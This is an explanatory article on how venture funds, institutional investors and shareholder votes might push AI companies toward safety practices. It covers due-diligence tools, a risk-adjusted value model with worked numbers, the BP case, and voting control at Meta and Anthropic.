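# Investor due diligence and shareholder pressure as means of making AI companies safer

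## What investors can demand of AI companies, and why they might

Investor due diligence means examining a company before investing in it and, in a wider sense, continuing to check on it afterwards. Shareholders apply pressure by talking to management, voting, or threatening to sell their shares. Both practices exist to protect the investor's money. Some researchers, fund managers and international bodies also want investors to use them to get AI companies to adopt safety practices, including risk assessment, testing, incident reporting, board oversight and the authority to delay a release. Investors can attach conditions to their money because building advanced AI requires so much of it, but it is less obvious that they have a reason to do so.

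### Kinds of investor and their points of influence

A venture fund buys stakes in young private companies, usually as shares with negotiated rights. Its money comes from limited partners, institutions such as pension funds and endowments, which can set conditions on its use. Corporate investors are companies that take stakes in AI firms, sometimes with a commercial interest of their own. For example, the chip-equipment maker ASML led the €1.7 billion funding round that the French developer Mistral AI raised in 2025. Institutional investors are pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, insurers and asset managers that hold shares on behalf of others. These groups overlap, since one pension fund can be a limited partner in several venture funds and also own shares in every large listed technology company.

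An investor can influence a company at three stages. Before investing, it can ask questions and walk away, which gives a company that needs cash a reason to answer. When the two sides negotiate terms, it can write its demands into the contract as board seats, rights to information or conditions on payment. Once it owns shares, it can use engagement, which means asking the company to change its practices through private or public dialogue. It can also file a shareholder proposal, a request put to a vote of all shareholders. In the United States, such proposals are usually not binding.

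Venture funds do most of their bargaining at the first two moments, which is when the protocols that some of them have adopted for AI deals apply. An institution that buys listed shares from another shareholder does not negotiate with the company, which receives none of the money. Funds such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund therefore rely on persuasion and votes. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), written with the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments, describes a chain of command linking the two kinds of investor, in which asset owners set expectations, the managers they hire build these into investment decisions, and company boards oversee the result. It advises investors to look first at holdings where AI drives core revenue or operates in high-risk areas.

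AI firms took 61% of the world's venture funding in 2025, $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, published in February 2026. Their share was 30% in 2022, but the doubling somewhat overstates their growth. AI firms had already raised $257.3 billion in 2021, at the top of the previous boom, and funding for all other firms has since fallen by about two thirds. Estimates also vary with the definition of an AI firm. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* cites an estimate of roughly 50% for 2025 from the data company Crunchbase, and puts AI's share at 80% of the roughly $297 billion that venture investors committed in the first quarter of 2026.

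For anyone who wants to use this money to influence AI companies, its distribution matters more than its total. The median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5 million, but deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the value, and the five largest alone came to nearly $63 billion. A safety questionnaire adopted by every ordinary venture fund would therefore reach many small companies but little of the money. The few investors able to put billions of dollars into a deal hold most of whatever influence there is over the largest private developers. Venture funding is also only part of AI spending. According to the OECD brief, it leaves out what public companies and governments spend on AI internally.

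### Due diligence as a form of governance

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the fullest theoretical case for using investor due diligence to make AI companies safer. It treats due diligence, insurance, auditing and procurement as four market mechanisms that can govern AI alongside regulation. According to the paper, due diligence works in two ways.

Due diligence can influence companies by steering capital. Investors use what they find to decide where to put their money, so a company that looks badly run pays more for capital or does not get it, and its competitors take note. Due diligence can also narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, which economists call information asymmetry. Managers who expect a sophisticated buyer to go through their records have a reason to keep good ones. For an AI company, the examination would cover the models,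 data quality, cybersecurity and exposure to lawsuits as well as the accounts. To make this easier, Tomei and colleagues want companies to publish standard figures, such as how much computing power they use each quarter for training and how much for safety work.

Such figures mostly do not exist yet. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, report that investors broadly accept the importance of trustworthy AI but have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators. Many struggle to tell companies that manage risk well from those that only promise to, so for now they have little basis for steering money toward safer companies.

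Due diligence aims to make the buyer "comfortable enough to go through with the deal", according to a handbook on mergers that Tomei and colleagues themselves quote. A buyer can be comfortable with a product that endangers other people. The theory that due diligence makes AI companies safer therefore depends on safety being worth money to the investor.

Investors sometimes have a plain financial reason to demand responsible AI. The World Economic Forum playbook points to the property company Zillow, which lost about $881 million on a house-flipping business in 2021 when its pricing models failed to adjust to a cooling market. It also points to the European Union's AI Act, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Finally, it cites the consultancy Bain's finding that companies with a comprehensive, responsible approach to AI earn twice as much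 profit from it. That finding deserves less weight because it is a correlation, and well-managed companies may be better both at using AI responsibly and at profiting from it.

### The formula, with numbers

To make the investor's choice precise, Tomei and colleagues use a standard way of adjusting an expected return for risk:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment. E(X) is the expected value, the average of all possible financial returns weighted by probability. The standard deviation σ(X) measures how widely those returns spread around the average. The coefficient λ is the investor's risk aversion, the amount of expected return the investor would give up to reduce σ(X) by one unit.

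Suppose an AI company has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. A safety programme would cost money and delay a product, which lowers the expected value to 97, but it would also make lawsuits and failed launches less likely, which brings the standard deviation down to 30. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Risk aversion λ | Value without the programme | Value with the programme | Investor's choice |
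|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 97 − 15 = 82 | Demand it |
| 0.3 | 100 − 12 = 88 | 97 − 9 = 88 | Indifferent |
| 0.2 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 97 − 6 = 91 | Reject it |

The break-even point is the cost of the programme divided by the spread it removes, or 3 / 10 = 0.3. Only the investor's risk aversion changes between the rows of the table, and Tomei and colleagues note that it is low in AI hype cycles. An investor in a boom may therefore reject the programme without making a mistake. This is a problem for the proposal because companies also raise the most money and build the fastest during booms.

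Their answer is partly that low risk aversion in a boom is often an error, produced by excitement and poor information, and that disclosure would correct it. They model this by letting risk aversion depend on the information gap I:

λ(I) = λ₀ · exp(s · I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion under full transparency, and s sets how that risk aversion changes when the investor lacks information. If s is negative, the investor is less risk-averse when it knows less. With λ₀ = 0.5, s = −0.5 and an information gap of 2, the investor behaves as if its risk aversion were about 0.18 and turns the programme down. If the gap is closed, its risk aversion returns to 0.5 and it demands the programme, as the theory predicts.

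But s can also be positive, meaning that investors become more risk-averse when they know less. Disclosure can then weaken their demand for safety. An investor with λ₀ = 0.2 and s = 0.5 has a risk aversion of about 0.33 when the gap is 1, enough to insist on the programme. Full transparency lowers that to 0.2, and the investor drops the demand. Tomei and colleagues plot both cases but do not estimate which describes AI investors, so the formula alone does not establish that better information leads to more demand for safety.

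Another weakness is that the standard deviation counts good and bad surprises alike. A venture fund that depends on a few very large successes may want a wide spread of outcomes, and would see two drawbacks in a programme that narrows it: the money spent and the lost chance of a very large success.

### Harm to people outside the company

The largest omission is harm to outsiders. Tomei and colleagues state openly that E(X) is the private return, which excludes this harm unless someone adds it. They also concede that the standard deviation may miss fines and legal liability.

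If the example also includes a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 of damage to other people, the expected outside harm is 50, half the expected value of the company. If the safety programme halves the chance of the accident, it reduces that expected harm by 25. The investor with a risk aversion of 0.2 still rejects the programme, because it leaves that investor worse off by 1. Courts could make the company pay for some of the damage, but only up to what the company has, and a shareholder ordinarily cannot lose more than its stake.

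Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have a selfish reason to count part of that 25. They own a little of nearly everything, so when an AI company damages a bank, a hospital chain or an electricity supplier, they bear part of the loss. The World Economic Forum playbook comes close to this argument when it urges investors to protect the stability of their whole portfolios and lists harm to the financial system and to supply chains among the risks of AI.

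Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the AI developer, and 10 of the 25 in avoided harm would have fallen on other listed companies. The programme costs the fund 0.03 through its stake in the developer and saves it 0.10 through its other holdings, so the fund should want the programme even if it is not risk-averse. The size of its stake makes no difference, because it owns the same share of the developer as of the other companies. The programme benefits the fund as long as the harm avoided at those other companies exceeds the programme's cost, which in this example requires more than 3 of the 25 to fall on them.

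This reasoning has several gaps. A death, a loss of privacy or a rigged election may never affect a share price, and share prices reflect people who own no shares only as customers and workers. The fund also pays the full cost of its own campaign but receives only 1% of the benefit, so each such owner would prefer that another did the work. Finally, the breadth that makes the fund care about spillovers also makes it care less about the spread of returns at any single company, since gains and losses largely cancel across thousands of holdings. This weakens the formula's reason for these investors to demand safety.

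A venture fund with a concentrated bet on one developer is not in the position of a market-wide owner, but its limited partners may be. Tomei and colleagues argue that when pension funds change what they expect of the managers they hire, the change passes down the investment chain. This is probably the most plausible way for a market-wide owner's concerns to reach a private AI company, though competition between investors for the best deals could weaken it.

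### BP after the 2010 oil spill

Tomei and colleagues cite the oil company BP as evidence that due diligence can reform a dangerous company, but the case is a very weak example of what investors can prevent. In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and the company later incurred $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements. Tomei and colleagues write that investor due diligence then spurred better governance and safety, and that BP allocated $5 billion a year to moving from high-risk hydrocarbons to renewable energy.

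Pressure on BP came after its 2010 oil spill, despite warnings well before then. Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball*, a January 2011 article by Ben Heineman, lists the findings of three inquiries into BP after a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City, including the lack of a uniform safety culture and inadequate oversight by senior management. BP nonetheless stayed in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of supposed leaders in responsible business, until June 2010. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ejecting BP and Anointing Halliburton*, its replacement was Halliburton, which had worked on the same well that caused the spill. A few investors were more alert. The mutual fund Pax World dropped BP essentially over earlier safety violations, according to 3BL Media's *BP's chickens are finally coming home to roost*, which also says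 that no large-scale selling by investors had yet followed the spill.

Tomei and colleagues cite Heineman's article as their source for the improvement in safety, but it contains no such finding. In it, Heineman criticises the official inquiry for ignoring BP's board. The article's one passage on shareholder action is, if anything, evidence against an improvement. Shareholders had sued over an earlier BP spill in Alaska and won a settlement that required changes in governance. After Deepwater Horizon, new suits alleged that the directors had failed to carry out that settlement.

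The $5 billion a year was a target for 2030, which BP announced in August 2020, ten years after the spill, as part of a plan for net-zero emissions (S&P Global, 2020). Building wind farms is also different from drilling safely, and around $9 billion a year would still go to oil and gas, according to the chief executive's note to staff, which BP published.

BP then abandoned the plan under pressure from investors. The activist hedge fund Elliott Investment Management built a stake of about 5%, and Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) describes how pressure on the company then mounted. In February 2025 BP announced in *Growing shareholder value* (2025) that it would cut planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and raise oil and gas investment to about $10 billion. It also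 dropped every target first announced in August 2020. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said BP had gone "too far, too fast", according to E&E News' *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*.

BP continued its retreat in July 2026, when it sold most of its clean-energy venture portfolio, and in October it announced a charge of $3 billion to $4.5 billion, mainly on its transition businesses (Norman, 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*). Investors did move billions of dollars at BP, but the clearest example is the cancellation of the programme that Tomei and colleagues credit to them. Elliott wanted higher returns, and renewable energy was not providing them. Shareholders who came to see an AI company's safety programme as a drag on the share price could likewise press the company to cut it.

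## Examining a private AI company before investing

Unlike a buyer of listed shares, a venture fund can set conditions before it invests. To use that position for safety, it has to screen how a start-up uses AI, question the founders, ask for evidence, write the answers into the investment terms and check again after investing. Since 2023, several investor groups and the OECD have published tools for parts of this work. These tools help most with which questions to ask, and much less with what counts as a good answer, what the contract should contain and when to turn a company down.

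### The Responsible Innovation Labs pledge

One widely signed pledge comes from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst, founded with two former executives of the payments company Stripe. In November 2023 it published five voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors, along with a how-to guide, the Responsible AI Protocol. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, explains what they mean for a start-up:

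1. Secure organisational buy-in, for example through a regular meeting on AI with people from every part of the company.
2. Foster trust through transparency, by publishing a statement of intended uses and risks, and a "model card" for each new model version that describes its uses and safety tests.
3. Forecast risks and benefits, including each model's reliability, security, bias and data.
4. Audit and test the product, monitor it for errors, involve humans in decisions and limit uses beyond the stated one.
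5. Make regular improvements, repeating the forecasts and tests as the product changes.

A fund that signs commits to much less. It agrees to encourage its companies to adopt the protocol and to consider it in due diligence, but it can still invest in a company that ignores all five points. The commitments are not binding, and the funds and start-ups police themselves, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*.

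Earlier plans for the protocol sounded stricter. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, written during drafting, said the protocol would be an "accountability mechanism". A month before the launch, Confino (2023) reported in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out any improvements.

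The US Commerce Department also played a smaller part than talk of a partnership suggests. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, appeared at the launch, but a department official said only that the department had "provided feedback" about its priorities, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*. The official hoped the commitments would be a bridge to regulation, while the article lists heading off top-down regulation among the effort's purposes.

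Thirty-five investors and about 15 companies signed at the launch. By 15 February 2024, the number of signatories had passed 100, according to *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That count includes "venture capital funds and others in the technology industry", so it can't be compared directly with the 35 investors.

It is unclear whether the group is still active in 2026. Its last known events are a symposium on AI and work in July 2025 and a summit for start-up builders planned for that September, which the Startups and Society Initiative advertised when it merged into the group. By then, Responsible Innovation Labs' *AI Builders* (2025) described the group's work as coaching, content and community for founders. It is also unclear whether the group ever reported on compliance, and press accounts of the launch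 mention no requirement to do so.

### Screening the use of AI

Suppose a start-up sells clinics an AI agent for repeat prescriptions. The agent reads the patient's record, decides whether a request is routine and, if so, sends the order to a pharmacy. It runs on a language model rented from a large developer, and the company wants $8 million. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

The fund first needs to decide whether this use of AI calls for more than an ordinary examination. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this, developed with the Australian fund manager Alphinity. The framework starts with a set of AI use cases and their environmental and social effects, then adds ten indicators of how well a company governs AI and a deeper assessment for specific risks. It draws on interviews with 28 companies, including large listed ones,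 so a start-up with nine employees may lack much of the governance that the indicators cover.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in 2026, has six steps, beginning with company policies and identifying harms. It sorts companies into three groups. According to the law firm Freshfields, investors belong to Group 1, the suppliers of AI inputs, along with data providers and hardware makers. The guidance gives this group only two practical examples for the initial scoping of risks: identifying which business relationships are developing AI, and forming a first understanding of what they are building.

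The examples for developers are far more useful to an investor. They cover who will use the system, foreseeable misuse, the scientific validity of the product and the danger that two harmless systems become harmful when they interact. They also include a short questionnaire for every system, with a deeper examination of any that show signs of high risk. The guidance advises companies to set their own thresholds for severity and likelihood. In June 2026 the OECD was still considering how to turn its AI principles into practical guidance for investors, according to Project Liberty Institute (2026), a body that works with investors on responsible technology.

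The prescription company should go straight to the deeper examination, because its product makes medical decisions and acts on them without a human. A fund that closely examined only companies training their own models would have missed it.

### Questioning the founders

Radical Ventures, a Toronto fund that invests only in AI and has backed the model developer Cohere, published its own questions in October 2023. Its Responsible AI for Startups framework is a spreadsheet in the form of a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong with a score for each. Morris and Rosenberg, in *Underwriting Responsible AI*, describe three categories. Hemmadi (2023), in *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*, gives sample risks for each:

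| Category | Sample risks | A question for the prescription company |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical impact | Sensitive or unintended uses that hurt people or violate human rights | Could a patient use the agent to obtain addictive drugs? |
| Regulatory compliance | Privacy, intellectual property, liability | Who is liable for a wrong order? |
| Technical risk | Too little scientific or real-world proof | On which patients has the company tested the agent? |

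The investor judges how likely each risk is, how serious it would be and what the company could do about it. Likelihood and seriousness determine the score. The possible remedies can change the size of the deal. For example, if the agent needs a pharmacist to review doubtful cases, the fund can make sure the company raises enough to pay one.

Radical's framework sets no threshold of acceptable risk, and Radical insists that the spreadsheet is not a checklist, so two funds could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same company. The scoring method can also understate rare disasters. If a fund rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a common method for risk registers, a rare fatal overdose scores 1 × 5 = 5, while frequent billing mistakes score 4 × 2 = 8 and rank higher. An investor worried about rare disasters would have to give severity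 more weight, or treat some outcomes as unacceptable whatever their likelihood.

In December 2025, Project Liberty Institute and two networks of venture investors, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, released a newer toolkit that concentrates on a start-up's dependence on others. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes questions that vary with a company's sector and stage and help an investor find blind spots, weak governance and reliance on a single model or supplier. An obvious question for the prescription company is what happens when the developer of its rented model changes it overnight. According to Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), the toolkit is meant to help investors work out what to ask and where to investigate further, and they should not send it to founders as a form.

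The toolkit focuses more than Radical's spreadsheet on whether the company keeps control of its own data and models. Such control makes the company more resilient and sometimes benefits its users, but it has less to do with preventing harm to people who never chose the product.

Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at Radical, told Hemmadi that founders who welcome a discussion of risk are "all the more attractive" to the fund. Their openness is a reasonable signal, but it becomes a weak one once founders know that investors look for it.

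### Asking for evidence

According to Lowenstein Sandler, investors who signed the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments would want to see risk forecasts, detailed auditing and testing protocols, proof that someone oversees the use of AI, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the product. This is a good list of documents to request, but investors must still decide how good the results must be and whether to trust a company's tests of its own product. The PRI, a UN-supported investor network, suggests that funds can use third parties to evaluate the technology.

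Suppose the founders of the prescription company say that their agent is 99% accurate. On a test of 5,000 requests, that means 50 errors. If 300 of the requests were unsafe and should have been refused, all 50 errors could be among them, so an agent with 99% accuracy could still be dangerous, approving one unsafe request in six.

A stronger answer would report results for the unsafe requests separately. The founders might show that the agent approved 3 of the 300, explain each failure and let an outside pharmacist check the labels. Even then, the fund should not treat the 1% failure rate as exact, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be nearly 3%.

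Some companies will not answer questions. Lee and colleagues invited companies to interviews, and 34% declined, citing market sensitivity or their limited work with AI. A start-up that needs cash will find it harder to refuse an investor's questions, unless it has other offers.

### Writing the answers into the investment terms

The published tools give less help with drafting the deal documents. The PRI suggests a clause on AI ethics, or a side agreement, in the term sheet, which sets out the main conditions of a deal. Twenty-one investors, mostly in security technology, have signed Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, committing to "ensure" that their companies test AI models robustly and look for dangerous emergent capabilities. The commitments cover new investments in which the signatory leads the round, and may appear in the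 deal documents "where appropriate". Companies should remain free to choose their own methods. The text contains no model clause, so each fund has to work out what a company must do and what happens if it doesn't comply.

For the prescription company, the terms could look like this:

| Subject | Weak answer | Strong answer with evidence | Possible term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "We are 99% accurate." | A report showing that 3 of 300 unsafe requests got through, with each failure explained | The fund pays the last $3 million only after an outside tester confirms an agreed error rate |
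| Incidents | "Nothing serious has happened." | A log of 14 errors, with causes and repairs | The company tells the fund about any error that reaches a patient within five days |
| Rented model | "Our supplier handles safety." | Results of the same test before and after the supplier's last update | The company repeats the test before it adopts a new model version |
| Delaying a release | "We would never ship anything unsafe." | Minutes showing that the medical director held back an update for three weeks | The medical director can delay a release, and only the board can overrule that decision, in writing |

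A company that gives strong answers already does most of what these terms require, so it can accept them with little extra work. If the answers are weak, the fund would be relying on the company's promise to improve, and it has more reason to hold money back or not invest.

Holding back $3 million gives the company a reason to take the test seriously, but also a reason to look for a lenient tester, so the fund should choose the tester. Holding back the money could also leave the company unable to pay for fixing what the test finds. The duty to report incidents informs only the fund, which may prefer to keep bad news quiet until it has sold its stake. To benefit clinics and patients, the contract must require the company to tell them too.

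### Checking again after investing

The OECD guidance recommends reviewing the initial scoping of risks regularly and after significant changes, such as a new product, entry into a new country or a restructuring. For the prescription company, such a change might be a plan to let the agent adjust doses as well as renew prescriptions. None of the original tests would cover dose changes, and a fund that checked only whether the company still met its refill targets would find nothing wrong.

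If a fund has enough influence, the PRI advises it to get AI metrics and reporting onto the board's agenda, and the Paladin signatories also mention board oversight. But as Axios points out, a venture fund does not usually control the companies it invests in, although several funds together may hold a majority. If the medical director delays the new version and the founders want to overrule the decision, an investor with one of five board seats can object and still be outvoted. Beyond voting, the fund can use any rights it wrote into the contract or stay out of the next funding round.

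### What funds actually do

Signing a pledge, using a checklist and refusing a deal show very different levels of commitment, and there is less evidence for the stronger ones. The early record is poor even for public statements. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) covered ten US venture firms and two start-up accelerators that were among the most active investors in generative AI, including Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Three of the 12 publicly committed to considering responsible technology in their investments, and one committed explicitly to human rights. The sample included General Catalyst and Insight Partners, which had both signed the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments. These counts are based on public statements, so they don't measure how carefully the firms examined deals.

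The best recent evidence on how well funds can examine AI companies is a Reframe Venture survey of 56 venture investors, conducted between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14% (about eight people) rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% (about 15) thought they had enough expertise in-house.

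The real figures for the industry may well be worse, because Reframe Venture distributed the survey through its own network and ImpactVC's, whose members are already interested in responsible or impact investing. It had hoped for 100 responses. Reframe Venture also offers training on responsible AI, so it benefits from a finding that funds lack expertise, though the respondents had no obvious reason to understate their abilities. The published results don't include how many deals the respondents changed or refused.

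Hemmadi reports that Radical has decided against investing in certain start-ups over AI safety risks, but gives no names or number, and there is little evidence of such refusals beyond the firm's own word. If true, this is the strongest sign that a fund's questions can affect its decisions, but it does not show whether the rejected companies changed anything or simply found another investor. Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre that helped Radical with the framework, expected start-ups to use it more than funds would. He predicted that venture firms would "try to come up with their own thing, just for a branding exercise".

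Limited partners could insist on more than branding. In early 2025 Reframe Venture, then called VentureESG, published interviews with 26 of the largest institutions that invest in venture funds. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that three in four saw significant long-term investment risk in the side effects of data and AI technology, but only 19% thought they had the expertise to develop an approach to it. They tended to rely on their fund managers' knowledge but admitted that they could not properly evaluate those managers. Judging by the later survey, few of the managers trust their own assessments either.

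Pandian and Dunbar, of the PRI, heard anecdotally that some limited partners avoid raising commercial or social concerns because they fear a sought-after fund will refuse their money. Reframe Venture thinks limited partners have more power than they realise, especially when funds are struggling to raise money, and says that some large ones already require reporting on AI. About half of the venture investors in its survey expected responsible AI to come up in their next fundraising. Reframe Venture suggests that institutions new to the subject start with simple questions such as "how do you think about responsible AI", though a fund could answer that by pointing to a pledge it has signed.

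## Using shareholder rights in listed AI companies

An institution that holds listed shares can publish its expectations of companies, raise concerns with them privately, vote, file its own proposal and, if nothing works, sell. How much these steps achieve depends heavily on who holds the other votes. At Meta and Anthropic, founders hold most of the votes.

### Publishing expectations and talking to companies

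Norway's sovereign wealth fund published its expectations on AI in August 2023. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the chief executive and the chief governance and compliance officer of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs the fund, set out three main demands:

- The board answers for the company's development and use of AI. It needs enough expertise for the risks involved, and should weigh fast deployment against harm to people and society.
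- The company can explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems. It tells people when they are dealing with AI, and gives auditors or regulators what they need to check its claims.
- The company looks for risks to society as well as to itself, studies what would happen if a system failed, and adds controls where the harm could be severe. Outsiders verify the systems and audit them regularly.

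NBIM expects the most from companies that develop or own AI systems. It also wants comprehensive regulation, which it thinks would benefit a fund with holdings across the whole market.

The document is useful for starting a conversation with a company, but it is a poor standard for judging one. In it, NBIM sets no minimum level of testing, doesn't ask who can delay a release, and doesn't say what it will do about a company that ignores the document. One developer could pay for an outside audit of every model, another could pay for a consultant's review of its AI policy, and both could claim to comply.

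Engagement lets NBIM ask companies for details about such claims. If a developer says that outsiders verify its models, NBIM can ask who tested the latest one, whether they saw the version that staff use internally, and what the company changed as a result. But these conversations are mostly private, so it is hard to tell from outside whether they led to any change. NBIM also owns only a percent or two of a typical large company and can't force an answer. Its votes are easier to follow because it publishes them five days before each meeting, early enough for other shareholders to copy them.

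### Voting and filing proposals

In February 2024, NBIM said it would back a proposal by the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, for Apple to report on how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal received 37.5% of the vote. A similar AFL-CIO proposal at Netflix got about 43% that June. In December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of using outside data to train AI. A proposal at Meta on misinformation from generative AI got about 17%.

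All four proposals failed, although the first three did well for requests that management opposed. Each was only a request for a report, and none would have given anyone the authority to delay a release.

Other investors have filed proposals about AI's emissions and financial returns. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality* (Felleca, Bird and Rojas, 2026) describes proposals for Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would carry out their climate strategies while data centres push up emissions. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In them, the group asks each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much revenue it would need for a competitive return on its investment, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

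These are reasonable questions for a pension fund, but they are not about safety. A company that had to publish disappointing figures might build fewer data centres. It might also release products sooner to improve the figures.

Changes to US rules have made shareholder proposals harder to use. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020, a shareholder who wants to file a proposal must have held $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. To be resubmitted, a proposal must have won at least 5% of the vote if it has been voted on once, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. In November 2025, SEC staff also stopped giving their view on most company requests to leave proposals off the ballot, a change that covered the season ending in September 2026. Companies could then exclude a proposal on their own legal judgement, and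 a shareholder who disagreed might have to sue.

### How to read a result

A low total can hide strong support among outside shareholders. If insiders all vote against a proposal and everyone votes, then:

outside support = total support / (1 − insiders' share of the votes)

If insiders hold 60% of the votes, a proposal with 20% total support has won half of the outside vote (20 / 40). Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 61% of its votes in 2024, so the 17% for the misinformation proposal was about 44% of everyone else's. That is more than the proposal at Apple got, although the Meta proposal's total support was less than half as large.

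Turnout matters too. If the insiders cast all 60 of their votes but the outsiders cast only 30 of their 40, a result of 20% now means 18 votes out of 90, or 60% of the outside votes cast.

Insider control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. It needs 25% of the vote to qualify for a fourth attempt. Where insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose the proposal, that requires 62.5% of the outside vote, so a proposal can win a majority of outside votes and still be barred from resubmission.

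### Who can vote at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the sale, divides its stock into five classes:

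| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared by all Class A holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
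| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. A proposal that the founders oppose fails even if every other shareholder supports it. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree, their Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so the public in effect decides.

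The founders control more than 50.1% of the general vote, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. About a third are Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, which leaves perhaps 11 billion Class A shares. On these rough figures, the founders own 15% of Class A and control about 57% of the general vote. A proposal they oppose could therefore get at most about 43%, and one that got 20% would have nearly half of the other shareholders' votes.

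Outside shareholders have no say over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's directors. Existing trustees choose new ones, who serve renewable one-year terms (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval.

Shareholders who believe that someone has broken the trust agreement can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own don't count towards the total. Based on the rough share count above, 10% of Class A would cost more than $90 billion at the offer price of $83, about as much as the whole public offering. An institution that bought in the offering can't qualify before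 November 2027.

The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold, so in practice enforcement is up to insiders. Shareholders do have other remedies. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue over whether directors balanced its duties, though directors have wide discretion in how they balance them. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company also has leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

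Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic but can't vote those shares. Google and other suppliers have contracts that set conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner notes that these contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The rights protect a commercial relationship, but they resemble a venture fund's investment terms more than anything a public shareholder gets.

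### Sharma's three tests

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that investors ask whether a company would keep a safety commitment after missing a revenue target. The company needs someone with the authority to pause a release, enough money to sustain a 90-day delay, and consequences for managers who bypass the rules.

Anthropic partly passes the first test. Before each model's release, a team assesses it for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company can delay the model or restrict access to it. But two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The company needs approval from both the board and the trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks.

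It is also unclear whether Anthropic's management or its board would prevail if they disagreed about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board. OpenAI's rules are clearer. Its chief executive normally decides on releases, but under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds.

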